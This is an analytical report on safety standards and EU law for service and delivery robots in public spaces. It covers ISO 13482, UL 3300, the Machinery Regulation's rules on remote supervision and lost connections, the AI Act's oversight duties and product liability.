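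The standard excludes toys, medical devices, boats, aircraft, robots for military or police use, and anything faster than 20 km/h. The 20 km/h limit defines the standard's scope and is not a recommended speed. A robot moving that fast would have to detect an approaching person about 14 metres away, given the reaction time, deceleration and walking speed used earlier. That is more than three times the range of SICK's outdoor scanner.

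ISO calls this a type-C standard, which covers a particular kind of machine. It builds on general standards, such as ISO 12100 for risk assessment and ISO 13849-1 for performance levels, and takes precedence where they differ.

### From a hazard to a measure

The maker begins by listing hazards. ISO supplies a checklist but warns that it is incomplete, and requires makers to pay particular attention to several things that matter on a pavement. These include wrong decisions by the robot, movements that are normal for the robot but surprise people, and people with different knowledge and physical abilities. The list also includes people who jump in front of the robot from the side or from a higher level.

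For each hazard, the standard sets out measures in the usual order of design, protective devices and information for users. It also recommends ways to check the result, from practical tests and measurements to examining the circuit diagrams and software.

In the guidelines' example method, the assessor combines the severity and likelihood of an injury into a risk index from 1 to 6, and the manufacturer decides the highest acceptable index, normally with a justification. ISO describes acceptable risk as the level that society's current values allow in a given context, but the people who bear the risk on a pavement have no part in the decision. The risk estimate also depends on who they are, since a blind adult may be unable to avoid a robot that a sighted adult can easily avoid.

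The guidelines' first worked example is a robot that fetches and carries for elderly people at home. It is 1.5 metres tall, weighs 150 kilograms, has one arm and travels at up to 1 m/s. At that speed it has 75 joules of kinetic energy. Its weight, size and arm put it in the high-risk sub-type of mobile servant robots. The assessors exclude some hazards by limiting the robot's use, ruling out steps, slopes of 5 degrees or more, knives and very hot objects. An owner can keep to these limits in a flat, but pavements have kerbs and slopes, so the maker of a pavement robot has to design for them or depend on the operator to choose suitable routes.

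The 2014 edition recommends performance levels for each sub-type. According to the guidelines, these are only a starting point. A maker whose own assessment leads to a lower level may use that level if it documents substantial reasons for doing so. Two makers with similar robots could therefore follow the same standard and build stop functions of different reliability.

### Stops, speed and contact

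ISO 13482 defines a protective stop as an interruption that allows "an orderly cessation of motion". It also defines zones around the robot that can move and change shape with it. The robot's sensors cover the monitored space. If someone enters the safeguarded space, the robot has to respond, for example by slowing down, changing course or limiting its force. If someone enters the protective stop space, it has to stop.

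Under the guidelines, a robot may also reach a safe state by adjusting its speed to the distance and speed of the people around it, instead of making a protective stop. This could prevent many of the halts that puzzle pedestrians at airports. With this approach, speed control and obstacle avoidance become safety functions and must meet the corresponding performance levels. For the reasons given earlier, a learned navigation system would not qualify, even if it steers well around a pushchair.

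ISO defines a safe state as one in which a robot does not present "an impending hazard". The definition doesn't mention the robot's location. A robot stopped on a road crossing is arguably an impending hazard to drivers, and so not in a safe state, but each maker has to draw that conclusion for itself.

For emergency stops, ISO 13482 refers to ISO 13850, which allows them only as a supplement to other safeguards. *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on how to keep robots and other autonomous systems compliant, cites this rule and distinguishes stopping a machine from withdrawing its authority to act. A robot that loses its authority might slow down, finish the current step or hand over to a person. *ARC-2* treats it as an open question whether such a withdrawal is itself a safety function that needs a performance level. The answer matters for remote supervisors, who usually intervene by granting or refusing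 permission.

The standard defines the safety-related speed limit as the highest speed that a point on the robot can reach without unacceptable risk. The maker has to work out this figure, as the standard sets no single limit for all the robots it covers. The speed may be relative. For example, if a robot moving at 1 m/s meets someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, their relative speed is 2.6 m/s.

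Contact is allowed if the manufacturer permits it. Under the guidelines for intended contact, the manufacturer should keep forces low enough to avoid pain and discomfort, and plan how the robot starts and ends the contact. That makes sense when a robot hands someone a cup, but a passer-by whom a delivery robot brushes against has not agreed to any contact.

The data behind these limits are the weakest part of the 2014 edition. ISO warns in the scope that no complete, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impact existed at the time of publication. In a footnote, it asks makers to consider whether the figures in ISO 13855, the source of the 1.6 m/s walking speed, suit elderly people and children. ISO promised more complete figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women in a future edition.

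### The second edition

The British Standards Institution's project notice, *Robotics*, gives the reasons for a revision. In 2014 the market was young and experience was limited, so the first edition paid too little attention to the hazards of particular types of robot. It also did not fully reflect what robot parts on the market could do. The revision was supposed to draw on the experience of manufacturers that had gone through certification and to produce "realistic" requirements. "Realistic" could mean clearer, or limited to what current sensors can do.

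ISO's member bodies voted on a draft second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), between August and November 2024. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 and still listed it at that stage, which comes before the final vote, in June 2026. In August 2026 the Serbian standards institute's catalogue still showed the 2014 edition as published and awaiting revision, so the second edition had not replaced it by then, and there is no sign that it has since.

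The 2024 draft covers stationary, mobile and wearable service robots in personal and professional use. The committee lists four main changes:

- It reorganised the document, with general requirements for all robots and a separate chapter for wearable ones.
- It removed the clauses on robots that carry people.
- It added clauses on cybersecurity and data protection, and on robots that use lifts.
- It expanded the coverage of wearable robots.

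The new edition has more exclusions, although its wider title suggests that it will cover the robots now on the streets. The draft leaves out cleaning robots that three other standards cover. It also leaves out "autonomous driving Cargo e-Transporters", self-driving electric goods vehicles that fall under IEC 63281-2-2, a category that may include some delivery robots. It contains no requirements for taking part in road traffic, so a robot that conforms to it could still misread a traffic light, as Starship's did in Tallinn. It also doesn't apply to robots built before its publication, so it won't cover the thousands already in service.

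The draft seems to become stricter about reliability. Its performance requirements for safety functions fill a 17-page annex that ISO labels "normative", which means a maker must follow it to claim conformity. The annex also includes a method based on the severity of an injury, its probability and the chance of avoiding it, so makers still have to use judgement.

Autonomous decisions get much less space, about a page in the 2014 edition. Autonomy was still low in 2019, and according to the guidelines, the clause was expected to grow as robots made more complex decisions. It still takes up about a page in the 2024 draft. The draft's list of main changes does not mention the promised injury data for children and elderly people, and the footnote about them is still there, but the scope no longer includes the warning about missing impact limits.

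### Crowds, manners and mischief

Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) argue in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* that the first edition cannot guarantee people's safety in public spaces. In their reading, it implicitly assumes that homes and offices present the same hazards as streets, and it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. They say it neglects crowds, social norms (including the distance people keep from one another) and people's misbehaviour. They want ISO to fill these gaps or write a separate standard.

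The 2014 edition requires makers to protect "any exposed person" near the robot and to consider foreseeable misuse, so the complaint about bystanders is overstated if taken literally. But such a general duty gives a test laboratory little to measure. The laboratory can check that the maker considered crowds, but there is no agreed way to test the robot in one.

The 2024 draft does little to change this for crowds. It has clauses on collisions, physical contact during interaction and the robot's stability after a collision, but none of its headings mentions crowds. Salvini and colleagues observe in their companion article that contact in a dense crowd is unavoidable and may even be desirable, so that the robot moves with the flow. A robot that must stop for everyone within three metres would hardly move at a busy station. Allowing light contact would solve that, but it requires force limits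 for children and frail adults, which are still missing.

The draft covers social norms slightly better, with clauses on making people aware of the robot, on mental stress and on status indication. A good status light could show whether a halted robot is waiting for someone or has broken down, which would reduce the confusion that Brown and colleagues filmed. No heading covers who gives way on a narrow pavement, how closely a robot may follow a person, or whether it may honk at people to make them move.

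To address misbehaviour by people, the draft includes protection against unauthorised use and a new clause on cybersecurity. These measures help against someone who takes over the controls, but not against someone who kicks the robot, puts a bag over its scanner or sends a child to climb on it. As before, the maker must treat such acts as foreseeable misuse, but the draft has no specific test for them.

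The first edition already has a clause on restarting after a stop. The draft adds separate clauses on restart interlocks, which keep a stopped robot from setting off again too soon, and on moving the robot in an emergency. A fire crew, for example, may need to move a disabled robot out of a doorway.

### Why the industrial standard does not help

ISO's rules for industrial robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), known as ISO 10218-1, are newer and more detailed, and a maker of service robots might hope to fall back on them. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), a comparison with the 2011 edition, finds that the new edition adds monitoring of speed limits and of standstill, and an interlock for restarting. The new edition also separates manual, high-speed manual and automatic operation more strictly, and specifies which safety functions must be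 active in each mode. A pavement robot could use all of these features.

ISO 10218-1 excludes service robots in places open to the public. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, an April 2026 working draft of rules common to industrial and service robots, defines an industrial environment as "a workplace where the public is excluded or restricted from access". It adds that people of any age or ability may encounter a service robot. The industrial standard can therefore rely on workers being trained, which can't be expected of people on a street. The same robot arm could fall under ISO 10218 in a bakery's factory but not in a café where customers can reach it.

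The industrial standard also assumes that a machine is safe without power, as Ding and colleagues point out, so it would not solve the problem of humanoids that fall over.

The common rules in the working draft won't settle the matter soon. They exclude robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers, and commercial floor cleaners, so they may apply mainly to machines that no other standard covers.

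### UL 3300 in North America

UL (2020) first issued UL 3300 in August 2020 as an "outline of investigation", a preliminary document for certification. It is now a national standard in the United States and Canada, published by the non-profit UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE). ULSE's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2024) dates the 2024 edition to 14 May 2024, while the American standards store lists 16 April 2025.

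UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025) covers robots for indoor and outdoor use, with many exclusions. Like the ISO draft, it excludes commercial floor cleaners, which have their own standard. It also excludes robots in kitchens, but covers robots that hand food directly to customers. A robot that is part of a security system, such as a patrol robot, may need to meet additional requirements.

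The standard's method differs from ISO's. According to ULSE's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*, it sorts robots into classes by height and mass and, for each class, sets speed limits and requirements for detecting and avoiding objects. Testers can check these requirements more easily than a manufacturer's reasoning about acceptable risk. But the classes don't account for where a robot works, and the same mass and speed are riskier beside a primary school than in a bank.

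UL 3300 also gives more attention to people at greater risk because of age, disability or illness. The robot must respond appropriately when they behave unexpectedly, and must signal its presence and path both audibly and visibly, which helps blind and deaf pedestrians. The examples in ULSE's *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025) are restaurants, grocery shops and banks, each indoors and controlled by one owner.

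### Remote supervision and lost connections

None of these standards appears to treat remote supervisors separately. In the first edition of ISO 13482, an operator is a person who starts, monitors and stops the robot and changes its settings, whether from the next room or another city. The standard's three modes roughly match the three forms of supervision described earlier. Monitoring corresponds to autonomous mode, and remote assistance to semi-autonomous mode, in which a person intervenes only partially. Remote driving is manual mode, a concept that comes from a technician controlling the machine from beside it with a joystick. ISO describes this mode as typical for teaching, teleoperation, fault-finding, repair and cleaning.

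The 2024 draft comes closer, with clauses on wireless command devices, on connecting and disconnecting them, and on using one device to command several robots. These clauses concern the device, and no separate clause covers the supervisor's workload, the age of the video picture, or how long a robot may wait for an answer.

Responsibility is also less clear when a supervisor is involved. The ISO guidelines assume that the manufacturer is fully responsible for what the robot does autonomously, and that a person who uses it as intended is not. If a supervisor approves a crossing and the robot then drives in front of a car, both had a part in the decision, and the guidelines don't cover that case.

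The scope of UL 3300 includes commercial robots whose ongoing operation needs no intervention by an "instructed or skilled person". Setting up the robot beforehand does not count as intervention. A restaurant robot fits this description well, but a delivery robot that needs a trained supervisor's permission at every crossing is a doubtful case, because the help is part of its normal operation. The scope does not mention remote supervision or loss of the communication link.

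ISO's committee for intelligent transport systems has a separate series, ISO 4448, for "public-area mobile robots", which focuses on pavements and kerbs. It is the obvious place for rules on giving way, stopping places and remote help. Its first part, published in 2024, is a technical report that provides an overview. Technical reports contain no requirements, so a maker cannot use this one to certify how a robot behaves after losing its connection.

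### What a certificate proves

UL Solutions, a testing company that also helps develop the standards, offers certification to both UL 3300 and ISO 13482. A certificate is evidence that someone other than the maker has checked a particular design against the standard, within the limits of use the maker declared. This is valuable because outsiders can rarely inspect a stop function or find out how its reliability was calculated.

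A certificate shows much less about whether a robot is safe on a particular street. According to the ISO guidelines, even identical robots present different risks, and need different protective measures, if they work in different surroundings or among different people. The 150-kilogram household robot could be certified and still be unsuitable for a library with a 6-degree ramp. ISO addresses its safety requirements to the manufacturer and the supplier, so a certificate doesn't show whether the operator has chosen wide enough pavements, cleans the sensors or has enough supervisors on duty at lunchtime.

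Software changes can make a robot's safety certificate outdated. If someone alters the software beyond the limits the maker specified, the guidelines require them to carry out a new risk assessment. An update that raises a delivery robot's speed in a crowd could be such a case. Safety can also depend on the operating mode. The German park robot kept to an acceptable impact force when it drove itself but exceeded it under remote control, so a certificate based only on tests in autonomous mode would not have covered the problem.

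The legal protection is limited too. The British edition of the standard, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), states that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". Its annex on European law adds that the presumption of conformity applies only within the standard's scope, so it may offer little protection for a robot on a road crossing.

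Judging the operation requires a different kind of standard, such as ISO 31101, which covers safety management systems for services that robots provide. *Trust and Safety* (2021) lists it as a working draft, and ISO published it in 2023. It applies to the company that runs the service and covers how the company manages risks, trains staff and deals with incidents. An operator with both certificates has a sound design and sound procedures on paper, but a city still has to compare the maker's limits of use with its own kerbs, slopes and crowds, or require a trial on the actual route. South Korea has its own certification scheme for outdoor robots.

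## What does European Union law require?

From 20 January 2027, a new service robot on a European street must comply with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, whose rules for moving machines only fit those with a driver, either on board or using a remote control. The new rules for driverless machines are in Annex III, which lists the essential health and safety requirements. A comparison by CEN, a European standards organisation, shows which requirements are new, including a section on remote supervision.

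In January 2026 several industry associations asked for part of the Regulation to be delayed, in CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026). The European Commission had received several such papers by April but foresaw no delay, according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). An amendment in July 2026, described below, did not change the application date either. The Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, and a Northern Ireland Assembly paper written after the amendment still gives the date as 20 January 2027.

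### Which robots the Regulation covers

A pavement robot is machinery in the legal sense because it has a motor and moving parts that work together for a purpose. The Regulation does not cover vehicles that need European type approval, such as cars and mopeds, but pavement robots do not normally need that approval because they are slow and have no seats. The Regulation exempts a patrol robot built specially for the police, but not a similar one that a security firm uses in a car park. It exempts research machines only for temporary use in laboratories, so a company that tests a prototype on a street must comply.

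The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use, as Serve and Starship do, so the rules apply even to a company that never sells its robots.

Robots placed on the market before 20 January 2027 remain legal under the old Directive. This covers the fleets now in service, including the robot that collided with the bus in Tallinn. The new rules apply to these robots only after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes new protective devices or stability measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change has to assess the robot again. A software update that raises the robot's speed could qualify if the robot then needs a longer-range scanner, unless the maker planned the update from the start.

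The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) contains a more important limit. In the version that Parliament and Council signed, recital 17 applies the Regulation to vehicles without type approval "except in respect of risks that might arise from circulation on public roads". National laws often treat the pavement as part of the road, so a maker could argue that a collision with a pedestrian is such a risk. On that reading, the Regulation would cover little of a delivery robot beyond its lid, battery and charging station.

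A narrower reading is more convincing, because recitals only help to interpret a law, and the binding text requires autonomous machines to detect people, with no exception for public places. On this reading, the recital excludes only the risks of taking part in traffic, such as crossing on a red light. That was the mistake in Tallinn, so a similar accident with a new robot might still fall under Estonian traffic law alone.

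### What the robot must do by itself

Section 3.3.3 of Annex III allows two ways to protect people from an autonomous mobile machine. The machine can work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or it can carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. The manufacturer uses one or both, depending on the risk assessment. A pavement robot needs detection devices because a pavement cannot be enclosed.

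The duty to detect covers any human, and any obstacle that could put somebody at risk, which would include the walking stick that a safety scanner may miss. But the section sets no detection distance, maximum speed or level of reliability. Under the general principles of Annex III, if the state of the art does not allow makers to meet an objective, they must come as close to it as possible.

Other sections set out the fail-safe principle. If a component of a protective device fails or is missing, the machine must stop or not start. Faults in the control system's hardware or logic and interruptions of the power supply must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker chooses how to meet these requirements and can turn to standards such as ISO 13482 for performance levels.

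Avoiding a "hazardous situation" requires more than stopping the robot. A robot that reacts to a fault by stopping on a road crossing has arguably created a hazardous situation, so its maker could not prove compliance just by showing that the robot stops reliably. Annex III contains no rule on whether the robot should stay there, finish crossing or go back. Section 3.3.5 adds that a steering failure must not affect the safety of an autonomous machine. This requirement is easy to meet on a wide pavement, where the robot can stop, but very hard halfway across a road.

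Two-legged robots fall over without power, but the rules on power failure do not allow moving parts to fall. The robots' makers may have to argue that no better solution exists yet.

No specific rule guarantees a passer-by a button that stops an autonomous robot from driving. Section 1.2.4 requires an emergency stop device on most machines, but under section 3.3.3 this requirement "does not apply to the travelling function". A driver must have a brake instead, with a backup where safety requires it, but an autonomous robot has no driver. A sweeping machine still needs an emergency stop for its brushes, and a maker's risk assessment may show that a delivery robot needs one too.

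Annex III does little about the restarts that confused passengers at the airport Brown and colleagues filmed. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this causes no hazardous situation. Mobile machines must give a warning signal before setting off only when they reverse. A separate rule requires a light or sound when a fault in an "unsupervised" machine could endanger people, which would help pedestrians recognise a broken-down robot. It is unclear whether a robot with a remote supervisor counts as unsupervised.

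### The supervisory function

Section 3.1.1 contains the definitions on which the rest depends:

- An autonomous mobile machine has a mode in which it ensures all essential safety functions in its area of operation "without permanent interaction of an operator".
- A supervisor is the person responsible for supervising such a machine.
- The supervisory function is remote, "non permanent" surveillance through a device that delivers information or alerts and accepts limited orders.
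- A driver is an operator responsible for the machine's movement, who may be on board, walk beside it or guide it by remote control.

Under these definitions, a robot that relies on a person at a screen to notice pedestrians is not autonomous, because it does not ensure its own safety functions.

Section 3.2.4 allows the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The Commission's 2021 draft did not include the third order, which lets a supervisor legally move a robot off a road. Approving a crossing is also allowed, since it amounts to telling a waiting robot to start. Drawing a route around a parked van is more doubtful, because the aim is to continue the delivery, not to reach a safe position. Much of what companies call remote assistance is therefore outside the supervisor's function or a borderline case.

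Under section 3.3, the robot must perform its safety functions by itself even when a supervisor gives an order. For example, if a supervisor tells the robot to start, it must still avoid hitting pedestrians.

The Regulation requires a supervisory function for autonomous machines only "where relevant", a qualification that was not in the 2021 draft. It does not explain the phrase, which may only restate the general principle that a requirement applies where the corresponding hazard exists. On that reading, a library robot that never leaves its charging station would need no supervisory function, and a slow cleaning robot in a hall with staff nearby might not need one either. A delivery robot clearly presents a hazard, because it can stop on a crossing, on a railway line or in front of a wheelchair ramp, often with nobody from the company there to move it.

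A maker could also claim that its robot handles every situation without help, so supervision is irrelevant. This would be hard to defend for a robot on public streets, but the maker assesses this first, and an authority would have to challenge the assessment afterwards.

According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group endorsed the first four chapters of the official guide on 5 November 2026. These cover cybersecurity, seats, vibrations and overhead power lines, but the notes on autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished. The Commission has confirmed that the guide will not be binding. During a dispute about seat belts at the April meeting, member states pointed out that courts would follow the legal text.

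The machine "shall not be able to operate" if its supervisory function is not active. "Active" presumably does not mean that a person is watching, because surveillance would then have to be permanent, and another provision describes it as "non permanent".

They fit together if "active" describes the device, meaning that the control station is switched on, the connection works and an alert would reach somebody, even if that person is looking at another robot. This reading matches the definition, which describes surveillance by means of a device, and it allows supervisors to respond to alerts, as Baemin's do. But the device could also be active with nobody in the room. No provision expressly requires a person to be on duty, although "supervisor" would mean little without one.

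The information must give the supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. A camera less than a metre above the ground, with a fence panel in front of it, hardly provides that. The system must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require intervention. The Tallinn robot could not have met this requirement before it entered the crossing, because it had not detected its mistake. Taken literally, the rule requires alerts even about errors that the robot has not detected.

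Another condition could make an emergency worse. The supervisor's orders are allowed to take effect only if the supervisor can see the machine's surroundings, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are operational. If a robot's safety scanner fails on a crossing, the supervisor is therefore not allowed to move it to the kerb, unless a bumper or second sensor counts as an operational protective device. The condition also covers the order to stop, so on a strict reading a supervisor whose video has frozen would lose the remote stop when it is most useful. Lawmakers can hardly have intended this, and a maker could defend a remote stop that always works by citing the general rule that nothing may impede stopping.

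Construction-equipment makers objected to the 2021 draft for the opposite reason. CECE's *Comments on the proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021) called the annex "over-prescriptive" and questioned whether some requirements were feasible, including some changes on autonomous machines. The complaint makes sense for an excavator on a closed site, where an enclosed zone provides most of the protection. For robots on a pavement, some of these rules are too rigid and others too vague.

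### Remote driving and lost connections

The supervisory function allows a person to steer a robot only to move it to a safe position. Anyone who steers it with a joystick for another purpose meets the definition of a driver, because they are responsible for the robot's movement and guide it by remote control. The driver must be able to see well enough to operate the machine safely, using cameras or other aids if direct vision is not enough. Each control unit must clearly identify the machine it controls, which reduces the risk of steering the wrong robot.

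The Regulation does not expressly deal with a robot that switches between driving itself and obeying a driver, though its general rules on operating modes help to some extent. The selected mode must override all others except the emergency stop, and if the modes need different protective measures, the maker must provide a selector or restrict some functions to certain operators. The rule that the robot must perform safety functions independently expressly mentions only orders given through the supervisory function. A maker should still keep the same speed limit and protective stop in both modes, because the German park robot became dangerous under remote control.

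| What the person does | Rules that apply | If the connection drops |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Supervisory function | No hazardous situation may arise; the robot may not operate if the function is inactive |
| Remote assistance | Supervisory function, if the help amounts to starting, stopping or moving to safety | The same |
| Remote driving | Rules for drivers and remote-controlled machines | The robot stops automatically and immediately when a validation signal is missing for a specified time |

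Remote-controlled machines must stop if the driver loses control, if they receive a stop signal, if they detect a fault in a safety-related part, or if the validation signal does not arrive in time. The last condition works as a watchdog timer. The manufacturer specifies the time limit, so half a second and three seconds could both be lawful. At 6 km/h, the robot would travel 0.8 metres in half a second and 5 metres in three seconds.

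For a robot in autonomous mode, Section 1.2.1 still requires that a failed wireless connection not lead to a hazardous situation. Section 1.2.6 extends this to any interruption, fluctuation or re-establishment of a network connection, and adds that the machine must not start unexpectedly and must still be able to stop. Neither section requires the robot to stop, so one that loses its mobile signal on a wide pavement could continue to the next good stopping place.

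The third rule bans the robot from operating without an active supervisory function. If a lost connection makes that function inactive, as it does on the reading suggested above, the robot has to stop operating, but it is not clear how quickly. Stopping at once in the middle of a road would create the hazardous situation that the other two sections forbid. The maker has to read the three provisions together to conclude that the robot may finish crossing before it stops operating.

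The conflict is sharper for remote driving, because the rule there requires the robot to stop immediately if the connection drops. If this happens while a driver is steering the robot across a road, the robot may be able to switch to autonomous mode and reach the far kerb. Whether the law allows this depends on whether the robot still counts as remote-controlled after the switch. A maker can avoid the question by letting the robot cross roads only in autonomous mode, with the supervisor's permission.

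### What the rules leave to the maker and operator

Annex III does not limit how many robots one person may supervise or set a time limit for responding to an alert. It also does not prescribe any training for supervisors. The maker must state whether particular training is necessary and include instructions for it, but decides what the training should contain.

One provision, section 1.1.6, bears on staffing. Its principles for reducing operators' fatigue and stress include avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This is a reason to use alerts rather than have one person watch four video feeds for a whole shift. However, it is only one of several principles to take into account, and it protects "operators", whom Annex III defines separately from supervisors. A person who starts and stops robots is probably operating them, so the principle should apply, but a maker could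 dispute this.

Section 3.6.3.3 requires the instructions to specify the characteristics of the robot's intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones. A city could compare these with its own kerbs, slopes and crossings. But the maker has to give the instructions to the user, so a city that does not operate the robots has to ask for them, for example as a condition of a permit.

Makers check most robots themselves, but an independent testing organisation, or notified body, must be involved if a machine contains a safety function that relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The European Commission confirmed in April that no standard can replace this check. A robot with a conventional scanner in its safety chain and a neural network for navigation does not need the check, which gives makers another reason to keep the network out of the safety chain.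 If the network decides when to stop for a person, the check may apply. It is debatable whether the rule covers a network that its maker trains once and then freezes, since such a network no longer evolves in use.

Harmonised standards were late as well. In April the Commission was still preparing its first decision to cite standards under the Regulation. Reviewers had checked around 670 existing standards to see which of the new requirements they do not cover. Standards that do not cover AI or cybersecurity will be cited in the Official Journal with a restriction, so a maker who follows them will still have to show separately that the robot meets the new requirements.

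The Commission can add machines to the list of those that need stricter checks if accident data justify it. But the study it commissioned relies mainly on workplace accidents. Its contractor could not use the European database that also covers injuries outside work, because the data structures were incompatible. Pedestrians injured by delivery robots will therefore rarely appear in such evidence.

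### The AI Act and the Omnibus

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the Union's general law on artificial intelligence and imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and product law requires a third party to assess that product. The robots this covers are mostly those whose safety functions use machine learning. A delivery robot with a learned navigation system and an ordinary safety scanner was therefore never likely to be high-risk.

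For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too readily, override it, and stop it in a safe state. In places this goes further than the supervisory function in the Machinery Regulation. For example, Article 14 is meant to prevent the excessive reliance of a supervisor who approves every crossing with one click, and the Machinery Regulation has no comparable rule.

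Legal scholars have criticised Article 14 as vague. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that the Act gives little guidance on how to make oversight effective and leaves developers' duties underdefined. Laux also cites research in which human overseers were unreliable. Article 14 does not make clear, for example, whether one person supervising twenty pavement robots provides effective oversight. But the article also covers software that sorts job applications, and no single number would suit both. It requires measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The technical standards that were supposed to supply the detail are late.

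In July 2026 the legislature took machinery out of this part of the Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws. For products in Section B, only a few articles of the Act still apply, and Article 14 is not one of them. Instead, the Commission has to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under powers from Parliament and Council. The European Union text requires these acts to reflect several parts of the AI Act:

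- the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight;
- quality management and the keeping of logs;
- monitoring after the sale;
- the reporting of serious incidents.

They have to apply by 2 August 2028.

The main argument for the move is that it avoids duplication. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French occupational risk body, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. Under the old arrangement, both laws could have applied to it, and the manufacturer might have needed one assessment for the AI component and another for the whole machine. Machinery rules also suit robots better, because the supervisory function at least specifies which orders a remote person may give, and a rule about stopping is easier to write for machines than for AI in general.

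The move did not create a gap in time either, because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in products to 2 August 2028, the deadline for the delegated acts. Until the Commission cites AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on the AI standards for the AI Act.

The machinery amendment came at short notice and "long remained contentious", according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standards. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over the list of product laws delayed the whole agreement in April. EUROGIP considers the duties reorganised, not abandoned, but warns that the effect depends on the content of the delegated acts. Parliament and Council can block such an act within two months, or four if they extend the period, but cannot amend it. The Commission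 therefore decides how much of Article 14 to keep, and might adapt it so closely to the existing supervisory function that little of it remains.

For remote supervision, the most serious loss is probably Article 26, which obliges the company using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The delegated acts do not have to reflect this duty. That is consistent in a way with the Machinery Regulation, which addresses makers and sellers and has no natural place for duties on operators. But at an airport where a cleaning contractor runs robots that another company built, the contractor decides who supervises them remotely, and the Union's machinery law does not regulate that decision.

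The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and functions that serve only automation or convenience do not count. The definition still includes components whose failure endangers health and safety. After Tallinn, it would be hard to deny that this covers a robot's traffic-light detection, even if its maker considers the software mere automation. Even so, the high-risk rules would apply only if the robot needed a third-party assessment.

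If the Commission faithfully reproduces the duty to report serious incidents, authorities would receive some of the accident data that are now missing. But the duty would apply only to robots with high-risk AI, which would exclude most of the robots described so far.

### What remains for national traffic law

A member state may not keep a compliant machine off the market for reasons that the Regulation covers. Under Article 5 it may set rules to protect people while others use the machine, provided that these do not require changes to the machine that are incompatible with the Regulation. Section 3.3.3 also leaves road traffic law unaffected. A state could therefore probably limit the number of robots per supervisor, require training or set a response time, because these rules concern the robot's use. Requiring a particular scanner would be legally riskier, because the Regulation governs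 design, unless the state could show that the scanner addresses a road traffic risk.

Three member states illustrate how differently this freedom can work out.

Belgium bans driverless vehicles except under temporary trial exemptions, which van der Schoor and colleagues describe. Before deciding on an exemption, the authority can examine the particular robot and route, and can in principle ask how many people will supervise the robot and what happens when its connection fails. But the answers bind only that project. The exemption lifts only the traffic rule, so the robot must still meet the Machinery Regulation.

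Estonia's parliament amended the Traffic Act in 2017 to give delivery robots general permission to use pavements throughout the country, within limits on size, mass and speed. The Act covers partly automated, fully automated and remotely controlled robots, so a company does not need a new legal basis when it switches from remote driving to supervision by alerts. The robot's user is responsible for it and must make it safe after an accident, a duty that came up in the Tallinn case. This duty supplements the Machinery Regulation well because it applies to the company's conduct on the day of the accident, not only to the robot's design.

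Germany has the most detailed rules, but they are for motor vehicles rather than service robots. Since 2021 its Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", who can switch off a vehicle's automation and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. If the radio connection fails, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, in the safest possible place and with its hazard lights on. A 2022 ordinance adds requirements for the supervisor's qualifications. Since December 2025, Germany has also allowed remote driving on public roads under the regulation mentioned earlier, for a five-year trial period.

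These German provisions cover several points that Annex III leaves open, including what must happen after a lost connection and what training a supervisor needs. Lawmakers wrote them for shuttles, cars and lorries on roads. The German road code directs vehicles to the carriageway, so a robot on the pavement generally needs special permission, and the local authority sets the conditions. The rules on lost connections may therefore be clearer for a passenger shuttle in a German city than for a delivery robot on the pavement.

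### Compensation after an accident

If these rules fail to prevent an injury, the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes it easier to claim compensation from the maker. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have to turn it into national law by that date. Software now counts as a product, and a maker can be liable for a defect that arises from an update under its control. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the maker refuses, or if the robot breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the Jersey City accident had happened in Europe with a new robot, the cyclist could therefore have used a breach of Annex III, such as a missing or faulty protective stop, to establish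 the defect. The logs that the Machinery Regulation requires from some autonomous machines are available only to authorities, so an injured person may need a court order to see them. A company that merely operates the robots is not normally liable under the Directive, so a person hurt because one supervisor had too many alerts to answer would have to rely on national negligence law.

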